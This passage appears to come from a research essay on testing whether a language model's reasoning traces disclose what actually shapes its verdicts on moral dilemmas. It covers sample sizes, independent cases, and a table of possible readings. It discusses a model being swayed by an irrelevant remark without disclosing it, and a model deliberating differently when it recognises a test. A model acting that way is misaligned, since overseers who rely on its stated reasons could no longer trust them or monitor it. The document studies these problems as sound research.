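T is the standard deviation of the true effect across dilemmas, and 0.45 is calculated from the approval rates of 70 and 60 per cent. If T is 15 percentage points, 350 runs per arm on a single dilemma estimate the average effect across dilemmas with a standard error of about 15 points, and more runs on that dilemma would barely reduce it. Spreading the same 350 runs per arm over 35 dilemmas reduces the standard error to about 4.4 points.

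She would need about 53 dilemmas, with ten runs per arm on each, to detect an average effect of ten points with 80 per cent power. The runs would use a total of 21 million tokens. Finding the dilemmas may be harder than paying for the tokens. If the model is as consistent as the typical model in the clinical study, only 18 per cent of candidate dilemmas will have mixed verdicts, so she would have to write nearly 300 to get 53.

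Variants of one dilemma don't count as separate dilemmas. Three of the 21 disputed scenarios in Madur's study were variants of the same case. Grouping related scenarios left 19 independent cases and raised the p-value for the increase in agreement between models from 0.026 to 0.038.

### What the results would support

Each row of the table describes a separate invented outcome.

| Reading | Results that would support it | Result that would count against it |
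|---|---|---|
| Early settlement with later argument | After 500 tokens, the forced answer already matches the final verdict in 95 per cent of runs. Opposing arguments with no stated recommendation rarely change it. | Resampling a passage from the second half of the trace often changes the verdict. |
| Real revision with disclosure | The forced answer changes from yes to no after a passage about disability, and stays yes when that argument is kept out. The trace gives disability as the reason. | The verdict is still no when the authority promises to leave disability out of its forecasts. |
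| Influence without disclosure | The director's remark lowers approval from 70 to 60 per cent, mostly through the traces. Too few traces give it as a reason to account for the fall. | The sentence about the director's new office lowers approval just as much, or human readers find enough disclosures that the scorer missed. |
| Effect of length alone | Approval falls from 80 to 70 per cent after 20,000 tokens, whether the text is reasoning or either kind of filler. | Approval stays near 80 per cent after filler and falls only after reasoning. |

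More than one reading can be true of the same model. It might settle on a view early in most runs but revise it in the rest, so she should look at the spread of results as well as the average.

A judgement settled early could still be careful, because the model may have weighed the main considerations while it read the request. The later text may also describe those considerations accurately. If length alone affects the judgement, the extra computation may have improved it or only moved the model towards its default answer, and the effect would not show which.

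The evidence for revision is also incomplete, because traces without the disability argument may differ from the others in ways that led to the "yes". The model may also recognise the request as a test and deliberate differently if a real authority asked.

Suppose the researcher showed that at least 43 of 560 "no" verdicts depended on the director's remark without disclosing it. An official holding one of the 512 traces that don't give the director's view as a reason still couldn't tell whether her verdict was one of them.
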